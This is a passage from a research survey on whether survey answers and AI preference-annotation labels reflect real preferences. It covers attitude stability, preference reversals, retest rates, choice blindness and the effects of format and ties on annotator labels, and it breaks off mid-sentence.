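Converse also found that stability fell as topics became more remote from daily life. Opinions about jobs and race were steadier than opinions about foreign aid, and party loyalty was steadier than either. People who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave answers on that issue that were nearly as stable as party loyalty. He used this to answer critics who blamed the instability on badly written questions, since the same question was reliable when put to people who cared about the issue but not when put to others.

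### Blaming the question

Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions. Someone with a firm view on housing may not know whether "leave it to private business" rules out subsidies, or which answer category fits their view, and may settle those doubts differently each time they are asked. Achen estimated how vague the questions were in this way and concluded that the vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in the earlier data.

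This kind of argument relies on a standard tool called the correction for attenuation. It treats each answer as the person's attitude plus a random error. Reliability, in this calculation, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the attitude. Errors weaken the correlation between two interviews, and the correction reverses the weakening:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}}$$

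Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the answers in the two interviews. If the observed correlation is 0.4 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the corrected correlation is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, so opinions that looked erratic look fairly stable after the correction.

The result depends heavily on the value used for reliability. Researchers can estimate it from three interviews if they assume that it stays the same and that attitudes change step by step. Write $t_{12}$ and $t_{23}$ for the true correlations between successive interviews. The observed correlations are then $r_{12} = \rho\, t_{12}$, $r_{23} = \rho\, t_{23}$ and $r_{13} = \rho\, t_{12} t_{23}$, so

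$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

In Converse's data the correlation did not fall with time. If all three correlations are 0.4, the formula gives a reliability of 0.4 and a corrected correlation of 1. Converse read this pattern as the public answering largely at random, but on this method it implies that nobody's attitude changed.

The method would give that answer even if Converse were right. Suppose 40% of people never change their answer, 60% toss a coin each time, and opinion is evenly split. All three correlations are 0.4, and the correction still gives perfect stability, because it assigns the coin-tossers an attitude in the middle and treats every toss as an error around it. Since the correction assumes that everyone has an attitude, its result isn't evidence that they do.

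### Averaging many questions

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and with enough questions they were nearly as stable as party loyalty. They also explained people's votes for president much better than single answers did.

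The Spearman–Brown formula shows why averaging helps. If $k$ questions correlate with one another at $\bar r$ on average, and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of the average is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.4$, one question has a reliability of 0.4, four together have 0.73, and ten together have $4/4.6$, or about 0.87. Reliability rises because the attitude shifts all ten answers in the same direction, while the errors partly cancel.

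In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) replied that averaging removes random noise equally well whether it comes from the questions or from people's opinions. Someone who leans vaguely towards government help but has no settled view on taxes, health insurance or job guarantees could still have a stable average over those questions.

If people's answers change between surveys because the questions are vague, rather than because people lack settled opinions, well-informed and poorly informed people should be about equally unstable. Earlier studies had compared people by their general knowledge of politics and found modest differences in stability. Freeder and colleagues instead tested whether people knew which candidate or party stood further to the left on each issue. Across six panels in the United States and Britain, they averaged each person's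 answers to four economic questions and correlated those averages over time. The correlation averaged 0.82 among people who placed the candidates or parties correctly on all four issues, and 0.34 among people who did so on none.

The same person also tended to give more stable answers on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they didn't, which can't be explained by some people answering more carefully than others. The researchers concluded that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

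That is strong evidence that much of the noise is in the opinions themselves. But the stable answers may not be personal convictions, because people may learn their party's position and repeat it. Freeder and colleagues take no side on this. Not everyone has accepted their low estimate. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* analysed panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s with a model that separates attitudes from measurement error. It found surprisingly stable attitudes across many policy areas in all three periods.

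### A store of considerations

In May 1987, a schoolteacher told an interviewer that the government should spend more because education was in crisis. In June, the same teacher said spending should be cut because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher had an opinion both times and seems to have understood the question.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, built a theory around cases like this. They call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a consideration. In their theory, most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. A question brings some of these to mind, partly by chance, but those the person has thought about recently are more likely to come up. The person then answers by averaging the considerations that came to mind.

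In their example, 80% of a person's considerations are liberal and 20% are conservative. If only one consideration comes to mind each time, the person gives the liberal answer 80% of the time and the same answer in two interviews 68% of the time. If three come to mind and the majority decides, the person gives the liberal answer 90% of the time and the same answer in both interviews 81% of the time. This would explain why people who think more about politics give steadier answers.

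It also explains why an earlier question can change a later answer. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States. The share was 73% among people who were first asked about American reporters in Russia, presumably because that question made them think about fairness.

To test the theory, the researchers interviewed people twice, a month apart, and asked what had gone through their minds. When interviewers had people stop and think before answering, about three-quarters expressed some conflict or ambivalence. Among people who explained their answers afterwards, those whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer in both interviews about 90% of the time. For those whose remarks were evenly divided, the figure was between 50% and 59%, close to chance, although these groups had only seven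 to eleven people per question. Conflict within a single interview predicted almost nothing about whether a person's answer would change. Like the teacher, people often thought of one side of the issue in one month and the other side in the next.

Zaller and Feldman thought both older accounts were incomplete. Converse's account assumes that people who guess have no relevant thoughts, but most people have plenty. The rival account attributes half or more of the variation in answers to "error" without explaining what that error is.

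On their theory, people usually form a preference only when asked for one, from ingredients they already have. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* similarly argues that citizens "have attitudes but not preferences", because their values and beliefs, though meaningful, are too incomplete and inconsistent to settle every choice.

This matters because Borsboom and colleagues require a valid measure to respond to something that exists. Even if a person had never reached a verdict, their answer could validly measure the balance of their considerations. But a single answer measures that balance poorly, and it is biased if the question brings only one side to mind.

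### Choosing one gamble and paying more for the other

In Zaller and Feldman's theory, the setting affects which considerations come to mind. Psychologists found that changing how people have to answer can also reverse their apparent preference.

Suppose a safe gamble offers a 90% chance of $10 and a long shot offers a 30% chance of $30. Each is worth $9 on average. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of gambles like this. Many chose the safe gamble but put a higher price on the long shot when they priced the two separately.

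Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that these reversals occur because pricing and choosing call for different ways of thinking. Someone setting a price in dollars starts from the dollar prize and adjusts downwards for the chance of losing, but not far enough. They might go from $30 down to $12 for the long shot, and from $10 down to $8.50 for the safe gamble. Someone choosing between the gambles has no reason to start from the prize, so the safe gamble's high chance of winning counts for more. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) later traced about two-thirds of reversals to overpricing of the long shot alone.

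If this person acted on both answers, they would pay $12 for the long shot, swap it for the safe gamble, and sell that for $8.50, ending up with no gamble and $3.50 less.

Random error can't explain the pattern, because it would produce reversals in both directions at similar rates. Most people who reversed did so in the same direction, choosing the safe gamble and putting the higher price on the long shot. Each answer might also be perfectly repeatable, in which case correcting for unreliability would not remove the conflict.

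In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded from results like these that people generally build preferences while answering, often because they have no ready-made ranking to report, and that the method of asking affects what they build. These constructed preferences draw on whatever considerations the question and setting bring to mind. They can still reflect things the person cares about. Both money and the chance of winning it are good reasons to want a gamble, but the person had not decided beforehand how to weigh them against each other.

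Developers face a similar problem when they choose between asking for comparisons, as in MultiPref, and scores, as in HelpSteer2, because the two methods may rank the same responses differently.

### Can experience reveal a preference?

Economists had good reason to resist this conclusion, since much of their theory assumes that people have consistent preferences. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the psychologists' results as applied to economics. They offered real money and tested many other explanations, but the reversals persisted.

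Plott later defended the idea of consistent preferences with his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), which holds that people have such preferences but need experience to find out what they are. In an unfamiliar task, people act on impulse. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, their choices become more consistent. On this view, reversals show that someone is new to a task, not that they have no preference.

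Cox and Grether (1996) found some support for the idea that practice reveals preferences people already hold. When people traded gambles in repeated auctions, with money at stake and feedback after each round, the typical pattern of preference reversals faded after several rounds. But practice can also create consistency. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that people in repeated auctions moved their valuations towards the previous market price, an effect they called shaping. If people had held the preference all along, the price set by others should not have affected it.

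If people who start with different formats or see different prices end up with the same preferences, experience has probably helped them discover preferences they already held. If their final preferences depend on their early experience, that experience probably created them.

Annotators rarely get the kind of experience Plott describes. Someone who chooses between two replies to a tired user never learns whether the user saw a doctor or felt better after sleeping. Any feedback annotators get usually comes from whoever runs the task, as with the practice pairs that Lv and colleagues used. Such feedback should make their choices more consistent, but it teaches them someone else's standard rather than helping them discover their own.

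### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues bring these lines of research together by sorting annotators' responses into four kinds. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of response | What produces it | Example | What it reveals about the annotator's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task demands it | Picking one of two nearly identical greetings | Nothing |
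| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Picking the gentler reply about a family quarrel because its first line mentions feelings | Something, but it may not hold in another setting |
| Measurement artefact | The measurement process fails | Picking the worse reply after misreading the instructions | Nothing |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps a weak one | Picking the shorter reply out of a lasting dislike of padding | The most |

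Ghafouri and colleagues write that genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fit with the person's related attitudes, and predict what the person does. They treat their categories as points along a continuum, so one response can have features of several. They distinguish the categories because each calls for different handling.

Non-attitudes are hard to distinguish from constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them by the content being rated. They treat erratic ratings of a routine greeting as a sign of a non-attitude, because a greeting gives little basis for a preference. They treat erratic ratings of a neutral reply to a controversial question as a sign of a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. This is sensible, but the researcher has to decide what a person could reasonably care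 about, and some annotators, such as those who have answered telephones for a living, may have strong views on greetings.

Stable answers don't distinguish genuine preferences from constructed ones either. A person who always starts from the prize when pricing a bet will overprice the long shot every time. Repeating a question in the same format can expose people who answer at random, but it can't show that a preference existed before the question or would hold in a different format.

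### From policy opinions to two texts on a screen

Annotators cannot prefer one text to another before reading both, so in a literal sense they form every preference on the spot, including the preference for the right name in the question about the South African president. But they can already have knowledge and tastes, such as knowing who the president is or disliking long answers. It is more useful to ask whether these are firm enough to produce the same choice each time.

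Comparing two texts should be easier than answering a question about policy. The annotator doesn't have to imagine what "government services" covers, because everything they need to judge is on the screen. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct. The political evidence also suggests that concreteness helps. Converse found that answers were least stable on the most abstract question, and Freeder and colleagues found that even people who didn't know the parties' positions had moderately stable views on easier issues such as abortion.

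But people can be inconsistent even when they see both options. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, mostly used questions that show two profiles, such as two election candidates, each described by a list of attributes. Respondents chose one, answered a few similar questions, and then saw the original pair again. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% switched, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had chosen at random.

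Jenke and King reject both of the older explanations. They consider it implausible that so many people lack preferences on major issues, and in four experiments, improving the wording of questions did not clearly change how often people switched. Putting the same introductory question before both showings of a pair, so that the same considerations would be fresh each time, didn't help either. This result counts somewhat against Zaller and Feldman, although one shared question can't control what else comes to mind.

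Their own explanation is that people choose partly at random even when they know which option is better. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice, and asked them to vote in four separate contests. Always voting for A was the best policy, but 45% didn't do so. Across eight such experiments, an average of about half didn't follow the best policy. Some of these people may have been hedging deliberately, so the figure probably overstates the randomness.

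If Jenke and King are right, someone with a real preference can still make an unstable choice, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But we can't tell from the overall rate of switching how many of the 23% had a real preference.

The candidates are also an imperfect substitute for AI responses. Their attributes are combined at random, so many pairs may be hard to choose between, whereas one of two AI responses may be plainly wrong. Jenke and King found that people switched less when the options differed more, but the reduction was far too small to explain most of the instability. On the other hand, two long replies about a family quarrel contain far more to notice than a short list of attributes, and an annotator may notice different things on each reading.

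Converse's idea of "issue publics" may be the most applicable to preference labelling. He found that each issue had its own limited group of people with real opinions, and that these groups only partly overlapped. Similarly, an annotator who programs may have firm views about how to comment code but none about how to console a widow. If so, whether an annotator has a real preference depends on the prompt.

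## Do annotators give the same answer twice?

One way to check whether an annotator has a firm preference is to show them the same pair again. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that even annotators who prefer one response will often change their answer, so a changed answer doesn't show that they had no preference.

### How often should a real preference repeat?

Suppose an annotator chooses response A over response B with probability $p$ every time they see the pair, and the second choice doesn't depend on the first. They choose A both times with probability $p^2$ and B both times with probability $(1-p)^2$, so the chance that the two choices agree is

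$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An annotator who chooses A 80% of the time gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time, since $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$.

| Chance of choosing A | Reward gap this implies | Chance that two choices agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 52% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 58% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% |

This test can barely detect weak preferences. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time agrees with themselves 52% of the time, and a researcher would need about 4,900 repeated pairs to distinguish that reliably from the 50% expected from random choices. Ghafouri and colleagues take agreement near 50% as a sign that an annotator probably has no preference, but a mild preference would produce nearly the same agreement.

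Very different annotators can also have the same repeat rate. Someone who leans 80–20 on every pair repeats 68% of their choices, and so does someone who is certain about 36% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. A reward model that had learned their leanings perfectly would predict 80% of the labels from the person who always leans, but only 68% of the labels from the person who often guesses. In general, if annotators repeat a share $a$ of their choices, the best accuracy any reward model can expect on their labels lies between

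$$a \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2a-1}\right)$$

In real retests, people who remember their first answer may repeat it to look consistent, which inflates agreement. Others may have a good reason to switch because their needs have changed.

### Noise or different people?

A repeat rate is more informative alongside the rate at which different people agree. Let $p_j$ be the probability that annotator $j$ chooses A, and $\bar p$ the average of these probabilities over all annotators. Write $W$ for agreement within annotators, which is the average of $p_j^2 + (1-p_j)^2$. Write $B$ for agreement between two people drawn at random, which is $\bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

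$$W - B = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$ is the variance of the leanings across annotators. If everyone has the same leaning, the two rates are equal, and people disagree with each other only because of the noise that also makes each of them switch. If people agree with themselves much more than with each other, their leanings differ.

The two rates separate the situations that can lie behind a three-to-one split:

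| Situation | Same person, asked twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Half always choose A and half guess | 75% | 62.5% |
| Three-quarters always choose A and a quarter always choose B | 100% | 62.5% |

Only the bottom row has a minority with a firm preference, which a better aggregation rule could protect. But the retest can't show whether that minority has different values or reads the question differently.

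Because a variance is never negative, annotators whose answers are independent should agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with each other. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so they should have repeated at least 73% of their own choices on the same pairs. That rate is still consistent with a lot of guessing, because annotators who were certain about 46% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest would repeat 73% of their choices. For the research reports that Lv and colleagues studied, the same reasoning gives a minimum repeat rate of 71%.

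### Three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, reports a direct retest on AI responses. Its 87 participants judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on the participant's personal details. Participants rated which answer they would prefer to receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

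Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs, without seeing their earlier answers:

| Strength of the first preference | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The overall rate equals what the formula gives for an annotator who picks one response 80% of the time and the other 20%. It could come from real but imperfect preferences like this, or from a mixture of firm preferences and guesses.

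In some of the 24 pairs that failed the test, participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than reversed their choice. Across the study, 18% of the judgements that passed quality checks were ties. Someone who answered at random but chose ties that often would pick the same side again only about 41% of the time, so even 58.6% may be better than chance.

The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is about 57% to 78%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the direction Bradley–Terry predicts, but chance could explain a 15-point difference in samples this small.

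Participants had good reason to be consistent, because they were judging answers to their own questions by their own tastes, whereas a contractor usually judges answers to a stranger's question. The researchers had also used a language model to pick pairs whose content differed substantially, but such answers can still be similarly appealing. When the model writing the personalised answers received ordinary instructions about using personal details, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9% of the time.

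The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences because slight ones were so unstable. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices, compared with 59.6% for a general-purpose language model asked to judge the same pairs. If people repeat 73.9% of their strong preferences, the formula gives a maximum accuracy between 74% and 85%, ignoring ties, so the reward model may already be close to the limit. Leaving out slight preferences made the test less noisy, but most datasets contain them, and a developer who discards the strength ratings can no longer tell which preferences are slight.

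People can give more consistent answers when the question depends less on taste. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues had eight people rate the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When annotators saw pairs again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. This suggests that people can compare two long texts twice and judge them roughly as similar each time. They might still change their answer when asked which text they prefer, since a shift of a fraction of a point can reverse a close choice.

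### Stable averages from unstable choices

Reported human reliability is close to 1 for some datasets, which seems hard to reconcile with people changing their answers on a third of pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), Ai, Liu and colleagues studied where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They kept the question, answer and product the same and placed the advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Twelve annotators compared the versions for 258 conversations, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without.

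The researchers split the conversations into random halves and estimated each position's popularity in each half. They correlated the two sets of four scores and adjusted the result for the smaller samples. Averaged over 100 splits, the reliability for overall preference was 0.975 with the sponsorship mark and 0.966 without it.

Those figures show that a new batch of similar conversations would give much the same popularity scores. Nobody in this analysis judged the same pair twice, so the figures can't show whether annotators would repeat their choices.

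Averages can be very stable even when single choices are not. Each half of the data contains about 129 comparisons between any two positions. Suppose every annotator has a 60% chance of choosing one position over the other. An annotator would then repeat a choice only 52% of the time, but the same position would win in both halves about 98% of the time.

Without the sponsorship mark, annotators liked advertisements late in the answer most (a score of 0.352) and advertisements before the answer least (0.132). These scores imply that, leaving ties aside, annotators chose the late position over the early one about 73% of the time. If every annotator had that same leaning in every conversation, they would repeat their choice about 60% of the time. They may instead have had firm but differing tastes and been much more consistent, and a split-half test can't distinguish between these two cases.

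Ai and colleagues also found single labels hard to predict. Annotators answered six questions, each with three possible answers. Across all six, a small language model trained on the human choices matched 51% of new labels when the advertisement carried the mark and 56% when it did not. It still beat eight leading language models without that training. Its errors could come from unstable annotators, differences between annotators, or patterns the model failed to learn.

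A reward model averages over many labels, so a high split-half figure can reasonably reassure its developers that annotators' random switching between answers has mostly cancelled out. However, a bias that annotators share would also raise the figure.

### The same reply, scored 10, 50 and 100

PRISM contains some accidental retests, because some participants sent the same message more than once and got the same reply. Participants rated responses from 1 to 100, and one person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

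Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical prompts from the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's scores for the two replies differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

The reply was the same both times in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different texts, as ratings are meant to allow, so this is not a 20% failure rate on a retest. The researchers then also required that the same model had written both replies, which left 44 cases.

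Calculating a rate from those 44 cases would require knowing how many identical replies received similar scores. The rate would be 7% if all 547 consistent pairs had involved identical replies from the same model, and 100% if none had. The researchers say they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are because they examined only inconsistent cases.

The 15-point threshold is also fairly low. The researchers justify it as more than roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. But if those shifts were normally distributed, about a third would exceed one standard deviation, so ordinary rating noise would often cross the threshold.

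They sorted the 44 cases into their four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Cases | Average difference in score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A correct answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
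| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers sorted the cases partly by whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. They classified all 18 cases involving generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks.

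Ghafouri and colleagues cite this pattern as evidence for their categories and against simple inattention. The evidence is weak because the pattern partly follows from how they sorted the cases. Someone clicking carelessly would also give erratic scores to greetings, and the same rules would classify those scores as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that their classifications are interpretations and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

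Ratings can also change even when pairwise labels stay the same. Suppose someone scores two replies 90 and 70 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Friday. Both scores fell by 30 points, which counts as a large inconsistency, but the person preferred the same reply both days. They may have become stricter or seen better replies in between. Conversely, if two replies score 71 and 70, a two-point change in one score can reverse the label while staying far below the threshold for a large inconsistency.

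An appendix to the paper gives a higher inconsistency rate, 56.4% of similar pairs for the median PRISM annotator. That can't be the median for the 388 annotators behind the 683 pairs. Only 103 of them (26.55%) had even one inconsistent pair, so the median rate was zero.

The 56.4% appears to come from a much wider pool, which the researchers used to check how much their results depended on the definition of "similar". That pool has 43,933 pairs and 1,396 annotators, of whom 99.4% had at least one inconsistent pair. It probably includes many cases of one person scoring several models' answers to the same prompt, as with the question about the South African president. If so, a 15-point gap often means only that the person thought one answer was better.

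In the check, the share of inconsistent pairs stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If people were reacting unreliably to the same material, their scores should be closer when the material is more alike. The scores don't get closer, and different replies to the same prompt would explain why.

PRISM shows that some people give the same text very different scores when they rate it more than once. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how often it would change a pairwise label. The paper's other dataset, PluriHarms, can't show this either, because its annotators rated reworded prompts but never the same prompt twice.

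### Defending the response they rejected

In 2005, psychologists led by Petter Johansson asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. This effect is known as choice blindness.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. Half of these choices were followed by a page showing a single response, where participants had to explain why they had picked it. Four times, each person saw the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

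Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged. Thirty-nine of the 50 people objected to none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps people failed to notice. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the response shown was not the one they had selected, so criticising the response wasn't enough. Eleven people objected at least once, and nine others never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Some written explanations also matched the original choice instead of the response on the page. A paid participant who suspects a fault in the website may decide it is easier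 to carry on.

Even so, many people wrote a justification for a response they had rejected moments earlier. This is good evidence that annotators are only weakly aware of what they chose and why. It also makes written explanations, such as those in HelpSteer3, less reassuring than they look, because annotators can give a sensible reason that they didn't use to make the choice.

But the experiment doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. Participants chose with both responses in front of them, and the swap came afterwards, when they could see only one. Someone who accepts the swapped response may still have preferred the one they chose. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but stay silent produce the same corrupted training signal as people who miss it. In ordinary annotation, though, nobody swaps the response after the click, so this kind of silence doesn't corrupt the training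 signal. In separate experiments on reward models, Wu deliberately reverses the labels, which the human participants never did.

The participants may also have cared little about many of the choices. They agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 63% for Anthropic's researchers. Wu's selection rule excluded near-duplicates but could admit two responses that differed in little more than a tenth of their characters. People have less reason to notice a swap if they think the two responses are about equally good. Other people might still have repeated their original choice every time.

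Wu never asked for the same choice twice, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities. Showing participants the pairs again a few days later would help. The unswapped pairs would show how often people repeat an ordinary label, and the swapped pairs would show whether defending a response they had rejected makes people more likely to choose it next time, as later experiments with faces found. If so, explaining a choice can help create the preference.

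## How much do format, wording and order change the choice?

Researchers test how format, wording or order affects a pairwise label by changing one of them and keeping the two responses the same. They might ask for scores instead of a choice, reword the question or swap the order of the responses. They then need to compare the result with a baseline, because people change many answers even when the task stays the same. In the three-day retest of AI responses, participants did not repeat about a third of their preferences. Most experiments on format or wording have not measured that baseline, so their best-known figures tend to overstate the effect.

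### Scoring one response or choosing between two

People can judge an item differently when they see it alone than when they see it next to another. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number of entries affected the offers only when students could compare the two dictionaries.

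Psychologists call these separate and joint evaluation, and both have drawbacks for judging AI responses. An annotator scoring one answer about pensions may not notice that it omits a tax rule until a second answer mentions it. But putting two answers side by side makes it obvious which is longer. Users normally see one answer at a time, so separate evaluation is closer to normal use.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared scoring with pairwise choice on AI responses. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as a third option. The researchers pooled three people's answers for each item and converted the scores into choices, so that a response scored 5 beat one scored 4. They reported that the two formats conflicted on 58% of 500 pairs.

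In most of those conflicts, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. This happened in 45% of pairs, while the formats picked opposite winners in 14%. (These add up to 59%, slightly more than the figure in the paper's text.) But when both formats gave a winner, they chose different responses about a third of the time.

Different people gave the scores and the choices, so the 58% includes ordinary disagreement between people, although some papers treat it as people contradicting themselves. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement among the people who made choices, giving one point for a match and half a point for a tie against a choice. Agreement between one annotator and the pooled choice of three others was 62.7%. The same rule gives 63.1% for agreement between scores and choices, so on this measure, changing the format as well as the annotator made little difference.

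That comparison slightly understates the effect of format because the scores and choices each pooled three people, which should have raised the agreement between them. But the pooling method may have added conflicts. The researchers rounded average scores to whole numbers when they measured agreement, and if they did the same here, averages of 5.33 and 4.67 both became 5, a tie that nobody had reported.

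The researchers also asked a few annotators to explain their answers. In one example, people comparing two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring them separately marked the dense one down. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern: annotators gave dense responses higher scores but chose accurate ones in comparisons. Format may well change which qualities people notice, but this evidence doesn't show which format generally favours dense responses.

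In a further test, annotators scored both responses from 1 to 7 while looking at them together. These scores conflicted with the separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. The scale was the same, so it can't explain the conflict. Seeing the other response might explain it, as in Hsee's experiment, but ordinary inconsistency can't be ruled out because nobody repeated the separate scoring.

Format also affected whether one AI system looked better than another. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI annotator's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to new prompts. Human judges compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges chose directly between answers, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When they scored answers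 separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one. The choice-trained model's lead of almost six points had disappeared, although with 553 prompts, the 0.7-point gap in the other direction is too small to count as a reversal.

### When the same people use both formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) used the same annotators for both formats. Thirty-three computer science students scored single responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same responses in pairs. The 720 pairs came from Anthropic's public dataset, and two students judged each pair.

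Their results allow a comparison between changing the format and changing the person:

| Comparison | Same answer | Tie against a choice | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student, scores and choices | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Two students, both scoring | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Different groups, scores and choices (Bansal and colleagues) | 41% | 45% | 14% |

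Reversals were less common between one student's scores and choices than between two students' choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scores and choices may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. That is possible, but testing it requires knowing how often students make the same choice when asked twice, which the table doesn't report. Format explains most of the mismatch if students repeat 90% of their own choices, but little of it if they repeat only 60% to 70%.

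The pairs on which students disagreed strongly also differed between formats, and the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that a pair's difficulty depends more on the task design than on the responses. But with two students per pair, chance strongly affects which pairs look disputed, so the correlation would be low even if format made no difference.

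Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that annotators agree more easily on which response is better than on how good each one is, though developers often prefer comparisons because they expect this. Agreement on the preferred response, corrected for chance, was 0.40 when students chose directly and 0.38 when the researchers inferred the preference from scores.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find an advantage for comparisons, but they studied judgements of Chinese paintings rather than AI responses. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, scored 150 paintings on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. They also compared the paintings in pairs and could declare a tie. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores.

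Each expert compared a painting with about 24 others on each quality but scored it only once, which could explain part of the advantage of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements, and that it was largest for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. The experts also knew which quality they were judging, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined. Comparisons may therefore help most when people share a criterion but use the numbers on a scale differently.

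### Ties and forced choices

Ties account for most of the conflict between formats and much of the disagreement between people using the same format. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), five people compared 120 pairs of AI responses and chose a tie 23% of the time. In 63% of their disagreements, one person chose a tie and the other preferred one response. When both people preferred one response, they agreed well on which, with an average kappa of 0.68.

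Two annotators can give different labels even when they judge the responses the same way. Both might find response A slightly better, but one reports a preference for any difference, while the other reports a tie unless the difference is large. If the developer removes the tie option, the labels no longer show this disagreement, and they depend partly on how people choose when they would rather report a tie.

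The Davidson model, which Zhao and colleagues use in one of their analyses, extends Bradley–Terry to ties. For a score gap of $d$ between the responses,

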